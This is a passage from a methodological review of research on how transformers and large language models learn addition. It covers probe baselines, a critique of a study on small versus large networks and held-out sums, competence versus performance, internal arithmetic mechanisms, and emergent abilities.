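Maltoni and Ferrara also tested whether the network needs the value of the sum. They fitted a linear probe that predicted the sum from the third layer, then removed the directions the probe had used. The network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

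This is good evidence that the network depends on those directions, but not that it uses regression. A network that stored the eight answer digits separately would also contain the value, because the value is a weighted sum of the digits. Replacing the signal for a single carry, as Quirke and colleagues did, would better distinguish the two accounts. If only the matching digit of the answer changed, the network would have to represent that carry separately.

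Both accounts may be right about the networks they describe, since those networks differed in size, number base and training data.

### What a linear probe has to beat

A linear probe may recover a quantity from a trained network even if the network did not learn to compute it. To check for this in the Collatz task in base 8, Gomezjurado Gonzalez used the same kind of probe to try to recover several quantities from the trained encoder, an encoder with random weights, and the input digits.

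| What the probe received | Remainder of n divided by 16 | Carry into the second digit from the right | Leading digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input digits | 100% | 100% | 60.7% |
| An untrained encoder | 100% | 100% | 85.2% |
| The trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| The trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder after division by 16 is easy to recover from a number's base-8 digits. It is the last digit, plus 8 if the digit before it is odd. For example, 173 is 255 in base 8, so its remainder is 5 + 8 = 13. Perfect probe accuracy on the remainder, or on the carry, is therefore no evidence of learning.

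The leading digit of the answer depends on several input digits, and the trained encoder did better than both baselines on it. But the probe was already 93.9% accurate at step 2,000, and the network did not generalise until about step 44,000. A probe can therefore read a quantity accurately from a network long before the network generalises.

A probe result therefore needs at least two comparisons, one with the raw input and one with an untrained network of the same design. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also fitted probes to random labels, and these probes performed only at chance. This check matters because a powerful enough probe could learn a task that the network itself had not.

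Maltoni and Ferrara's value probe would fail the comparison with the raw input. The sum of two binary numbers is a weighted sum of their digits, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, so a linear probe could recover it exactly from the input, while their probe had a typical error of 0.28. The evidence for their account therefore has to come from removing the directions. The control removed random directions, which may contain little of the network's activity. A fairer control would remove directions that are unrelated to the value but along which the activity varies as much.

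### Does an approximate mechanism count as the rule?

Maltoni and Ferrara object to calling the circle method an algorithm. In their view, the network only approximates the trigonometric formulas numerically, and it can't add with a different modulus, whereas a program could. Kruthoff has a similar reservation about the word, because the carry method in those networks doesn't extend to longer numbers without further training on them.

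Approximate calculation alone is weak evidence that a network hasn't learned the rule. A network trained on addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs. If it gives the highest score to the right answer for every one of them, it computes that table exactly, however rough the scores are. It can't add with other moduli, but its input has no place for a modulus. Whether it has learned "the rule" then depends on whether that means addition modulo 113 or modular addition in general, and studying the weights more closely can't determine which meaning to use.

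Testing every five-digit sum is much less practical, so an account of the mechanism would be more useful there. But such accounts are still far less exact than the networks they describe. Quirke and colleagues identified the components that their five-digit model used for addition. When the other components were replaced with averages, the model kept 94% of its accuracy, but only 62% in a harsher version of the test. The complete model made no errors in a million sums. An account this incomplete can help researchers choose which sums to test, but it can't guarantee that the network gets a rare sum right.

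## A study with four held-out sums, examined step by step

An experiment in *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) supports the claim that small models generalise and large models memorise. Barron and White trained four transformers of different sizes on single-digit arithmetic and withheld four questions. Only the smallest network answered them correctly. The result is striking, but it comes from a single pair of numbers, and the networks differed in more than size.

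### Four networks and four questions

The data consist of all 200 sums and differences of two numbers from 0 to 9, written as text such as "<3+4=7>". Barron and White withheld the four that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5) and trained on the other 196. Because they withheld both orders, a network can't answer 5+7 by recalling 7+5.

Three of the networks have one layer and one attention head. They differ only in width, the number of values that represent each character, which is 14, 28 or 56. The fourth has six layers, six heads and a width of 384, a standard design from nanoGPT, a program for training small language models. Training lasted 30,000 steps. Every 250 steps, Barron and White asked each network every question ten times, because each network generates its answers at random according to the probabilities it has learned.

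| Network | Parameters | Addition | Subtraction | Withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 14 | 1,460 | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| Width 28 | 5,260 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| Width 56 | 19,940 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| Six layers | 10.63 million | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |

The three larger networks correctly answered every expression they had been trained on and none of the withheld ones. In a separate experiment, Barron and White trained networks of the same four designs on 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". The smallest got 8.2% of the capitals right, and the other three got all of them right.

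Barron and White conclude that a small network cannot store its training examples, so it has to find the structure behind them, while a larger one can store them and does. In notes on the code, also titled *Too Big To Think*, Barron, under the account name Josh-ee, writes that the smallest network "cannot memorize all arithmetic mappings" and learns the operation instead.

The researchers had originally trained the largest network with dropout and weight decay, and the others without either, so they retrained all four with no dropout and a weight decay of 0.1. The pattern was the same. They also trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps, in case it would generalise late, but it still got none of the withheld questions right.

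The researchers also tested the smallest network on numbers up to 19, leaving out questions with only single-digit numbers. It got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. They therefore describe its success as narrow extrapolation within the trained range, not as evidence of a general procedure for arithmetic.

However, this was a harsh test. No training question contained a two-digit number, so the network could not have learned to process one. The extra digits also moved the equals sign to an unfamiliar position, and Shintani's network failed almost completely when extra zeros caused a similar shift. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence of how the smallest network adds single digits.

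### What forty correct answers measure

The forty correct answers come from only four sums, each attempted ten times. Ten attempts at 5+7 by the same trained network are ten draws from the same probabilities, so they measure how consistently the network gives that answer, not how many different sums it can answer.

Suppose the four questions were an independent random sample of unseen questions, and the network answers a fraction p of such questions correctly. It then gets all four right with probability p⁴, which is 5% when p is about 0.47. Four correct answers out of four therefore give a 95% lower bound of only about 47% on its accuracy. Forty out of forty, sampled the same way, would have given a bound of 93%.

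The usual formula for error bars does not show this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula gives an error bar of zero whenever every answer is right. For small tests, they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which has a lower limit of 51% for four successes out of four.

Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the four questions are related. A network that gets 5+7 right will probably get 7+5 right too. If the two sums count as one question and the two differences as another, the bound from the first calculation falls to 22%.

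Even a precise score for this network would be little evidence about the effect of size, because the claim is about how networks of each size tend to turn out. Each training run therefore counts as one observation, and the main experiment has one run per size. If size made no difference and one of the four networks happened to generalise, it would be the smallest one time in four. Retraining with equal regularisation gave the same pattern. If the two sets of runs were independent, the smallest network would be the one to generalise both times by luck only one time in sixteen. That makes pure luck less likely, but two runs per size are very few, and both used the same withheld pair.

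Barron and White fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce their runs, but they don't report any runs with other seeds. Josh-ee's notes mention slight variation between runs but give no figures.

Other experiments suggest that the seed could matter a great deal. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for networks that succeeded and one for those that failed. They warn that a single run at each size can therefore mislead researchers about how large a network has to be to succeed. On a counting task, average accuracy even fell as networks grew over some ranges of size, because fewer runs succeeded, though the successful runs did not get worse.

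Adding seeds can change a study's classifications even when it already uses several. Song and Ye classified 1,736 combinations of network size and prime by whether every run showed a delay before generalising. Using five seeds instead of ten changed the classification of 76 combinations.

### Choosing the checkpoint and the size

The table shows each network's scores from the best of about 120 evaluations, which were run every 250 training steps and included the withheld questions. The smallest network got a perfect score in several evaluations, which suggests that its accuracy rose and fell in between.

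Such a choice can matter a lot. Suppose a network has no rule and guesses each withheld answer at random from three plausible candidates, such as 11, 12 and 13 for 5+7, guessing afresh at each evaluation. It would get all four right in one evaluation out of 81 on average, but over 120 independent evaluations it would have a 77% chance of doing so at least once.

Evaluations from one run are not independent, though, and several perfect scores are harder to get by luck than one. The larger networks also had 120 chances each and never got a perfect score. So the choice of checkpoint probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but it does mean 40 out of 40 is the smallest network's best score, not its typical one.

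The same choice hides that the network of width 28 briefly got a couple of the withheld additions right early in training, then got them wrong after about 5,000 steps. Its 0 out of 40 comes from an evaluation with a higher total score. Barron and White suggest that the change may be a transition from generalising to memorising. With one run, we can't tell such a transition from a few lucky answers.

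Barron and White found the smallest width, 14, by starting at 1 and increasing it until a network learned the arithmetic task. They don't state whether learning the task included getting the withheld questions right. If it did, they chose 14 partly because a network of that width passed the test, whereas they got the other two widths by doubling.

### A thousandfold difference in learning rate

The learning rate controls how far training moves the parameters at each step. The three small networks started with a rate of 0.01 and the largest with 0.00001, a thousand times lower. *train_shakespeare_char.py*, the nanoGPT settings file for the largest network's design, uses 0.001. Barron and White equalised the dropout and weight decay in their control experiment, but not the learning rate.

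In the extended run, they lowered the learning rate by another factor of ten. AdamW, the training method nanoGPT uses, typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so multiplying the number of steps by the starting rate gives a rough limit on how far each parameter can move.

| Run | Steps | Starting learning rate | Steps × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widths 14, 28 and 56 | 30,000 | 0.01 | 300 |
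| Largest network, main run | 30,000 | 0.00001 | 0.3 |
| Largest network, extended run | 1,500,000 | 0.000001 | 1.5 |
| Standard nanoGPT settings for this design | 5,000 | 0.001 | 5 |

Larger networks usually need smaller changes to each parameter, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. The last three rows describe the same design, though. By this measure, the network could change less in 1.5 million steps at the lower rate than in 5,000 steps at the standard rate.

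The low learning rate also made weight decay much weaker. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Although the nominal weight decay was 0.1 for both, it therefore shrank the smallest network's weights a thousand times faster than the largest network's, at least at the start. In the extended run, it shrank the weights by at most one part in ten million per step, or about 14% over the entire run. In Song and Ye's networks, many of which generalised late, it shrank them by one part in a thousand per step. Since weight decay can strongly affect how soon a network generalises, the extended run is weak evidence that this network would never generalise.

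None of this explains why the networks of widths 28 and 56 failed, because they had the same learning rate and weight decay as the smallest network. The comparison between widths 14 and 28 is the best evidence in the study. But one learning rate may suit some widths better than others. Neither of the wider networks trained for more than 30,000 steps, and a larger network may fit its training data first and generalise later, as Song and Ye found with modular arithmetic.

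### Could the smallest network have memorised the answers?

Barron and White's explanation holds only if the smallest network is too small to store the 196 answers. The addition answers run from 0 to 18 and the subtraction answers from −9 to 9, so each answer has 19 possible values. Choosing one of 19 values takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits, so all 196 answers need at most about 833 bits.

The smallest network's 1,460 parameters would store about 5,260 bits at Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 1,150 at Song and Ye's 0.785. Either would be enough to hold the answers, but both figures come from larger networks with other designs. The low end of Nguyen and colleagues' range, 0.5 bits per parameter, would give 730 bits, which is slightly too few. So the network could probably have stored the answers, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

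The smallest network got 8.2% of the capitals right, although matching 50 countries to 50 capitals takes only about 282 bits, well within all of these estimates. That is a reason to treat the estimates with caution, but it doesn't show that the network couldn't have memorised the sums. For the capitals, it also had to recognise country names of different lengths and spell out each answer letter by letter. In the arithmetic task, the digits are always in the same places and the answer has at most two characters.

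A direct test would be to shuffle the answers among the 196 training expressions and train the smallest network on them. If it learned to reproduce the shuffled answers, a lack of capacity to memorise could not explain why it generalised from the real ones.

Barron and White's results also give a reason to doubt the proposed cause. When they trained the networks on arithmetic and capitals together, the network of width 28 could no longer learn everything. It scored 95% on addition, 97% on subtraction and about 88% on the capitals. They note that this shortage of capacity should have made it more likely to learn the rule, yet it got none of the withheld questions right. The smallest network also failed on them, but it scored only 31% on addition, so it hadn't learned its training sums.

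### Larger networks in other experiments

Lee and colleagues' network had the same number of layers and heads, the same width and almost the same number of parameters as Barron and White's largest. It also used the same dropout and weight decay as that network's main run. It was trained on far more varied data than the 196 expressions, and it could partly handle a 5 in a position where the training data never had one. So a network of this size can do more than memorise answers.

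The two tests differ, though. The training data for Lee and colleagues' network could still include 5 and 7 added together in other columns. In single-digit arithmetic, 5+7 appears nowhere else, so a network has to infer the answer from other sums, such as 6+6.

Barron and White also conclude that no network in their study both memorised and generalised, but this limit does not apply to all large networks. Du and colleagues' network learned four-digit addition along with 2,000 wrong answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model design with about half a billion parameters, from scratch on the same kind of data. They again found signs of both mechanisms, although this network has nearly fifty times as many parameters as Barron and White's largest.

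### An experiment that would test the claim

A better experiment would withhold each pair of digits in turn. There are 45 pairs of different digits, each with four expressions, and ten pairs of equal digits, each with two. Some pairs need separate scores because the network would have to write an answer it had never seen in training. Withholding 8 and 9, for example, removes the only two sums that equal 17.

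Each combination of size and withheld pair would need many seeds. If all 20 runs succeeded on a pair, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be 86%. The sizes should include several widths between 14 and 28, where the result changed, and more between 56 and the largest network. The largest network has more than 500 times as many parameters as the width-56 network, and a different number of layers. Varying only the width first would separate the effect of size from that of depth.

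The researchers should make the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate and weight decay for each network size. A second withheld pair could serve as validation data for choosing the settings and the checkpoint, leaving the test pair for one final evaluation. They should continue training long after the network fits its training data and report accuracy throughout, so that slow learning isn't mistaken for failure. They should also record the wrong answers, because frequent answers of 11 or 13 to 5+7 would suggest that the network was copying a neighbouring sum.

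This would be feasible. Barron and White's 1.5 million steps took about 24 hours on one graphics card, so training the largest network for 30,000 steps would take about half an hour. Running 55 pairs with 20 seeds each would take about 22 days on that card, plus time for tuning and longer runs.

Training networks of each size on shuffled answers too would test the proposed cause. If Barron and White are right, mainly the networks too small to fit the shuffled answers should generalise, and larger ones should keep failing even with tuning and longer training. If the larger networks succeed with a different learning rate or after more steps, the original difference came from the training settings. If success varies between seeds and pairs but not with size, the smallest network succeeded by chance.

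## From tiny models to claims about neural networks in general

If the largest network still failed on 5+7 in an improved version of Barron and White's experiment, we could conclude only that this design, trained on those 196 expressions, does not work out the missing sums. Lee and colleagues' network is almost the same size and learned addition from other data, so the failure would not show that large networks are unable to learn it.

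### What one success or one failure refutes

One transformer that learns a task refutes the claim that no transformer, however it is trained, can learn it. A failed attempt shows only that a particular combination of network design, data and training settings doesn't always work. Even if that combination fails every time, another may succeed.

Some vision researchers, for example, had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed that feedback might not be necessary. They stressed the difference between a sufficient mechanism, which is enough to solve a task, and a necessary one, which every solution must include. The success of networks with feedback can show only that feedback is sufficient.

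Failures are evidence about how often a recipe works. If all n runs of a recipe fail, and the runs differ only in their seeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 95% after one failure, 63% after three, 26% after ten and about 10% after 30. Getting it below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and it applies only to the recipe tested.

A success also refutes less than it may seem to. The 57-parameter adder shows that a transformer can learn ten-digit addition with fewer than 100 trained parameters, but it doesn't show whether a network that small could learn it if the columns weren't lined up in advance.

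We need a proof to show that no training recipe will work. The storage limit provides one, since 62 parameters can't hold a table of every ten-digit sum, however we train them. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites another, by Merrill and Sabharwal, which shows that transformers that have to answer immediately can't solve many problems that require a sequence of steps. Writing out intermediate steps extends what these transformers can do, so a proven limit may no longer apply when the conditions change.

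### Finding out why a network failed

A low score on unseen sums has many possible causes besides inability. Most of them are easy to check in a small network.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Train ten times longer | Loss or accuracy keeps improving |
| Too little data | Add new sums, with the number of steps fixed | Accuracy on unseen sums rises |
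| Poor settings | Try other learning rates, weight decays and batch sizes | Another combination works |
| Awkward number format | Reverse the answers or pad the numbers | The network learns the same sums |
| Unlucky seed | Repeat with at least ten seeds | Some runs succeed |
| Too few parameters | Widen the network | Training accuracy rises |
| A mistake in the code | Run a task that others have already solved | The network fails on that too |

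The first check is how well the network fits its training sums. If training accuracy is low and the loss is still falling when the run ends, the network is undertrained. If accuracy is low but the loss has stopped falling, the learning rate may be wrong or the network too small. Training on only 20 sums is a quick way to find gross mistakes. Nearly any working network can memorise that many, so a failure suggests a bug or a very bad learning rate.

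If the network fits its training sums but fails on unseen ones, the researcher can next plot its scores on both against the number of training steps. A curve can flatten before learning has finished, because many training programs gradually lower the learning rate to almost zero, and the parameters then barely change. Continuing the run at that rate would make little difference, so the researcher has to start again with a longer learning-rate schedule.

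Grokking is another reason to distrust a flat curve, since accuracy on unseen sums can stay low for a long time before it rises. Training for 10% longer is therefore a weak test, and it is better to train for ten times longer, preferably with several strengths of weight decay. No finite run can rule out a later rise, so a careful researcher would report that the network did not generalise within, say, 400,000 steps, rather than that it can't generalise.

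Exact match can also hide progress. A network that gets no whole sums right may be getting more digits right every thousand steps, which is a good reason to keep training it. The loss on unseen sums is also useful because it can fall before any answer changes.

To rule out poor settings, researchers run a sweep, training the network with many combinations of settings. Five learning rates, three strengths of weight decay and ten seeds make 150 runs, which is practical for a network that trains in minutes. If the best result comes from the highest or lowest learning rate tried, the range was too narrow. As with checkpoints, researchers should use validation sums to choose the best settings.

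A positive control is a set-up that other researchers have already shown to work. Someone whose network fails on three-digit sums could first use the same code to repeat Lee and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 reversed sums. If that fails too, the problem is probably in the code. If it works, the researcher can change one thing at a time until accuracy collapses, and the last change is the most likely cause.

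Ma and colleagues' ordinary transformer, which answered 1% of unseen sums correctly after about 800 updates, would be a good candidate for these checks. Training it for 8,000 and then 80,000 updates would show whether accuracy was low because the run was too short. If accuracy stayed near 1%, the next step would be to let the network write one digit at a time, starting with the units.

Fixing a model's failure can sometimes show what caused it. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that models trained from scratch to add were less accurate than models that had first trained on ordinary text. Giving a model with random parameters the token vectors from a pre-trained model rescued its performance. The architecture could therefore learn accurate addition, but training on sums alone had not produced a good enough representation of the numbers.

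### How accurately large language models add

A large language model is a transformer, usually with billions of parameters, trained to predict text of all kinds. Sums are a tiny part of that text, and nobody controls which ones it includes.

Razeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, compared models' accuracy on arithmetic with how often the numbers occurred in their training text. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. We would expect such a gap whether the models had memorised common sums or learned better representations of common numbers, so we can't tell from the correlation which they did.

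Being large doesn't guarantee that a model can add. Quirke and colleagues surveyed 180 publicly available language models and found that only 7% added reliably, while most of the small transformers they trained to add made at most ten errors in a million additions.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence on leading models in *AI-rithmetic*. They asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two random numbers and write just the answer, with 100 pairs of numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run computer code. It usually used a short program to do the addition, and it made errors when it didn't run the program or miscopied the result.

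Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In a *close carry* error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For 341+265, the tens add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry answers 506 instead of 606. In a *misalignment* error, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. It might treat 555555+123456 as 5555550+123456, so its answer begins with 5679 instead of 6790.

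Close carry errors follow a simple pattern in several of the models. If a model has a fixed chance p of making an error at each close carry, whatever happened at the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry. If p is 1%, accuracy would be about 98% on a ten-digit sum with two close carries and about 82% on a 100-digit sum with 20.

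Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake, and the counts were often close to the prediction. The fit was best for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use error-prone strategies and have not learned a reliable way to add. That seems right, but an unreliable method is very different from a memorised list. There are about 10^150 pairs of 75-digit numbers, so practically none of the test sums of that length can have appeared in training. A model that gets even some of these sums right must have some general method. Independent errors are roughly what we would expect from a general method carried out imperfectly.

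The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. It would also be unsafe to infer a general limit on mathematical ability from a failure at addition, because an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in May 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*).

### Competence and performance

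A model that gets one carry in a hundred wrong raises the old question from psychology of whether a mistake shows a lack of knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how cognitive scientists separate *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They also drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor control of their hands may be enough to explain this.

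Millière and Rathkopf define competence in a way that doesn't require a machine to know anything. It is the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it, and all three have counterparts in arithmetic:

- The test may demand something extra. When Shintani added zeros to sums that a network could mostly do, accuracy fell almost to zero, though the arithmetic was the same.
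- The model may have too little computation available when it answers. Models that fail when they answer at once can succeed when they write out intermediate steps.
- Another process in the network may interfere. In Nanda and colleagues' modular adder, memorised answers kept performance on unseen sums poor after the circuit for the rule had begun to form.

"Ideal conditions" should not include more training, though, because almost any network would then count as competent at almost anything. To test what a *trained* network can do, we should keep its parameters fixed and change the test. Whether that *kind* of network can learn the task is a separate question, which requires new training runs to answer. It is debatable whether Swaroop's networks were competent to begin with, since they got almost no unseen sums right until Swaroop replaced their weights with regular waves.

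The distinction would also be useless if it excused every failure. Someone who blames a failure on an obstacle should name the obstacle, remove it and show that performance improves. Firestone gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee that lived with a human family. Chimpanzees might fail to learn speech only because of their vocal tract, so Nim was taught sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. With the most obvious obstacle gone, it was safer to conclude that the ability was missing.

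*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) tested twelve language models, which scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary sums but at most 7.5% when symbols replaced the digits. The paper concludes that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule. That conclusion is hard to draw from these scores, because with symbols a model also has to keep translating between an unfamiliar notation and the one it learned. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar dispute about letter puzzles. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and critics replied that the new version required counting, which the models did badly. For addition, a fair control would give a model practice with the symbols before testing it.

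The same paper reports that models gave different answers to a+b and b+a in up to 20% of cases. This seems more damaging because both orders use familiar digits, but such inconsistency is strong evidence against a rule only if it occurs more often than the model's ordinary error rate predicts. A model that gets 90% of sums right, with independent errors, would get exactly one of the two orders right in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs.

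Repeated attempts can help distinguish an occasional mistake from a missing ability. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tests models on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7, and compares how many problems they solve in one attempt with how many they solve at least once in 32 attempts. A model that solves a problem only sometimes is still able to solve it, provided the answer is too long to guess easily. A sum of two single digits has only 19 possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one about 82% of the time. With eight-digit numbers, guessing would be very unlikely to produce even one success in 32 attempts.

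Another option is to look at the probabilities behind the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions. The probabilities also show how close a wrong answer was. A model that answers 506 for 341+265 came much closer if it gave the correct first digit, 6, a probability of 45% than if it gave it 1%.

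### Inside large language models

Researchers disagree about whether large models have an addition algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that they rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron applies a rough rule, such as raising the score of every answer within some range or with a certain pattern of digits. For 128+367, suppose one group of neurons raises the scores of answers from 480 to 500 and another raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Only 485 and 495 fit both rules, and a third rough rule could decide between them. Together, such rules can give the right answer to most sums, even though none of them performs addition.

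Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach a different conclusion about three models with between six and eight billion parameters. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In all three models, the internal vector for a number follows a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle.

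To add 41 and 27, a model can add the positions on each circle, as in the Clock method for modular addition:

| Circle | 41 | 27 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | It is even |
| 5 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 steps | 1 | 7 | 8 | It ends in 8 |
| 100 steps | 41 | 27 | 68 | It ends in 68 |

The circles alone can't distinguish 68 from 168, but the straight line can, because it represents the number's approximate size. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices together. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible outputs.

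To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, then replaced the vector for the first number with the vector from another sum. This raised the score for the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. When they inserted only the part of the vector that fits the helix, the score rose by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. Inserting a polynomial fit instead raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore carries most, but not all, of the information the model uses. These tests used only sums the model got right, so they don't explain why GPT-J gets a fifth of the sums wrong.

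The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that responds to one point on the ten-step circle is active for all answers with a particular last digit, and someone who studied only that neuron could reasonably call it a heuristic. The dispute is then partly about whether many such neurons together amount to an algorithm. Maltoni and Ferrara raise the same issue for a small network when they object to calling the circle method an algorithm.

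Large models may also process the digits of a number separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate processing for different digit positions even in models that receive 147 as a single token, with no visible digits, so these models must have learned which digits each token contains. This fits the helix fairly well, since the ten-step circle represents the units digit.

### Which findings reappear

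Several findings from small networks appear again in models hundreds or thousands of times larger. The circles are the clearest case, because researchers first worked out the method in one-layer networks and then found a version of it in three language models. The match is not exact, because the language models also use a straight line, which small modular adders don't need since their answers wrap round, and the language models' circles suit decimal numbers.

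Carries are also difficult for models of both sizes. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) studies sums of several three-digit numbers and, as Bie and colleagues summarise it, attributes the errors to the models' inability to anticipate a carry that passes through several columns. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network had the same problem. But the cause can't be entirely the same, because the small network improved when it was given a second layer, and GPT-J already has 28. Similar errors are a reason to look for a similar mechanism, but they don't show that there is one.

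How the numbers are written also matters in both. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, so a seven-digit number ends with a group of one. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that every group was full. Models that appear to read one digit at a time did not show this pattern, but they made more misalignment errors overall.

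Near-perfect accuracy is the main finding that has not carried over to language models. Small transformers can learn to add numbers of a fixed length with almost no errors, but the language models that Bie and colleagues tested without tools could not match this on long numbers. The comparison is unequal, because a specialised adder is trained only to add and sees far more sums of the right kind. The gap can vanish on short sums, as in *Modular Arithmetic*, where two Llama models got 100% of a set of simple additions right.

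The evidence on subtraction is mixed. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that eight language models were less accurate at subtraction than at addition, while all four models in *Modular Arithmetic* scored at least 99.5% on simple subtractions. Whether there is a gap between addition and subtraction therefore depends on the choice of models and problems.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

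If a skill appears suddenly at some model size, experiments on smaller models will miss it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Arithmetic was one of their main examples. Across a wide range of model sizes, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with a few digits, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

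In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jump can come from the scoring rule. When they gave credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose steadily with model size.

Suppose a model with a million parameters gets 60% of digits right, and each tenfold increase in size halves the error rate per digit. If errors at different digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the per-digit accuracy raised to the power of the number of digits.

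| Parameters | Single digits right | 11-digit answers right | 51-digit answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60% | 0.4% | practically 0% |
| 10 million | 80% | 8.6% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 95% | 57% | 7% |
| 10 billion | 97.5% | 76% | 27% |
| 100 billion | 98.75% | 87% | 53% |

Accuracy on individual digits rises gradually. Yet when the models are scored on whole 51-digit answers, the first three appear unable to add, and the last three appear to gain a new skill. A small test can make the change look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the model with 100 million parameters would have a 63% chance of scoring zero. A researcher who had tested only the three smallest models could easily conclude that transformers can't add long numbers.

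Scoring doesn't explain every jump. In real models, errors are spread unevenly over the digits. Bie and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to be either very close to the right one, often because of a single carry, or very far from it, often because of misalignment. If a larger model suddenly learned to line up its numbers, its accuracy on single digits would jump as well. Experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues with hundreds of seeds point the same way, since their networks tended to either succeed or fail, with few in between.

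Exact match is still a useful measure even when another score rises smoothly. Someone who wants a bank balance needs every digit to be right, so the sudden rise in the last column is a real improvement for them. Accuracy on single digits is more useful for predicting what a larger model will do, because it improves long before whole answers do.

### Why it is hard to extrapolate across sizes

Even a good measure doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. Song and Ye studied one task and one family of networks, and could run thousands of experiments, but they still missed the exact limit when they extrapolated from primes up to 139 to slightly larger ones. Going from ten million parameters to 100 billion is a ten-thousandfold increase, and many things besides size change along the way.

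Small networks are often trained on the same data many more times than language models are. Lee and colleagues' network made about 5,000 passes through a set of 4,000 sums, while language models typically make only one or a few passes through most of their training text. Many small-network results concern the stage after a network has fitted a fixed list of sums, which a language model may never reach. Language models' training text also contains numbers in dates, prices and page references as well as in sums. This can help with arithmetic, as the transplanted token vectors did, or hinder it, for instance by making rare numbers harder to handle.

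Language models can also write out intermediate steps before answering. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, models wrote an average of 2,702 tokens per attempt on ordinary addition and 7,391 on base-7 multiplication. A small adder that writes only its answer can't work through the steps in the same way, so its failure is weak evidence about a model that can.

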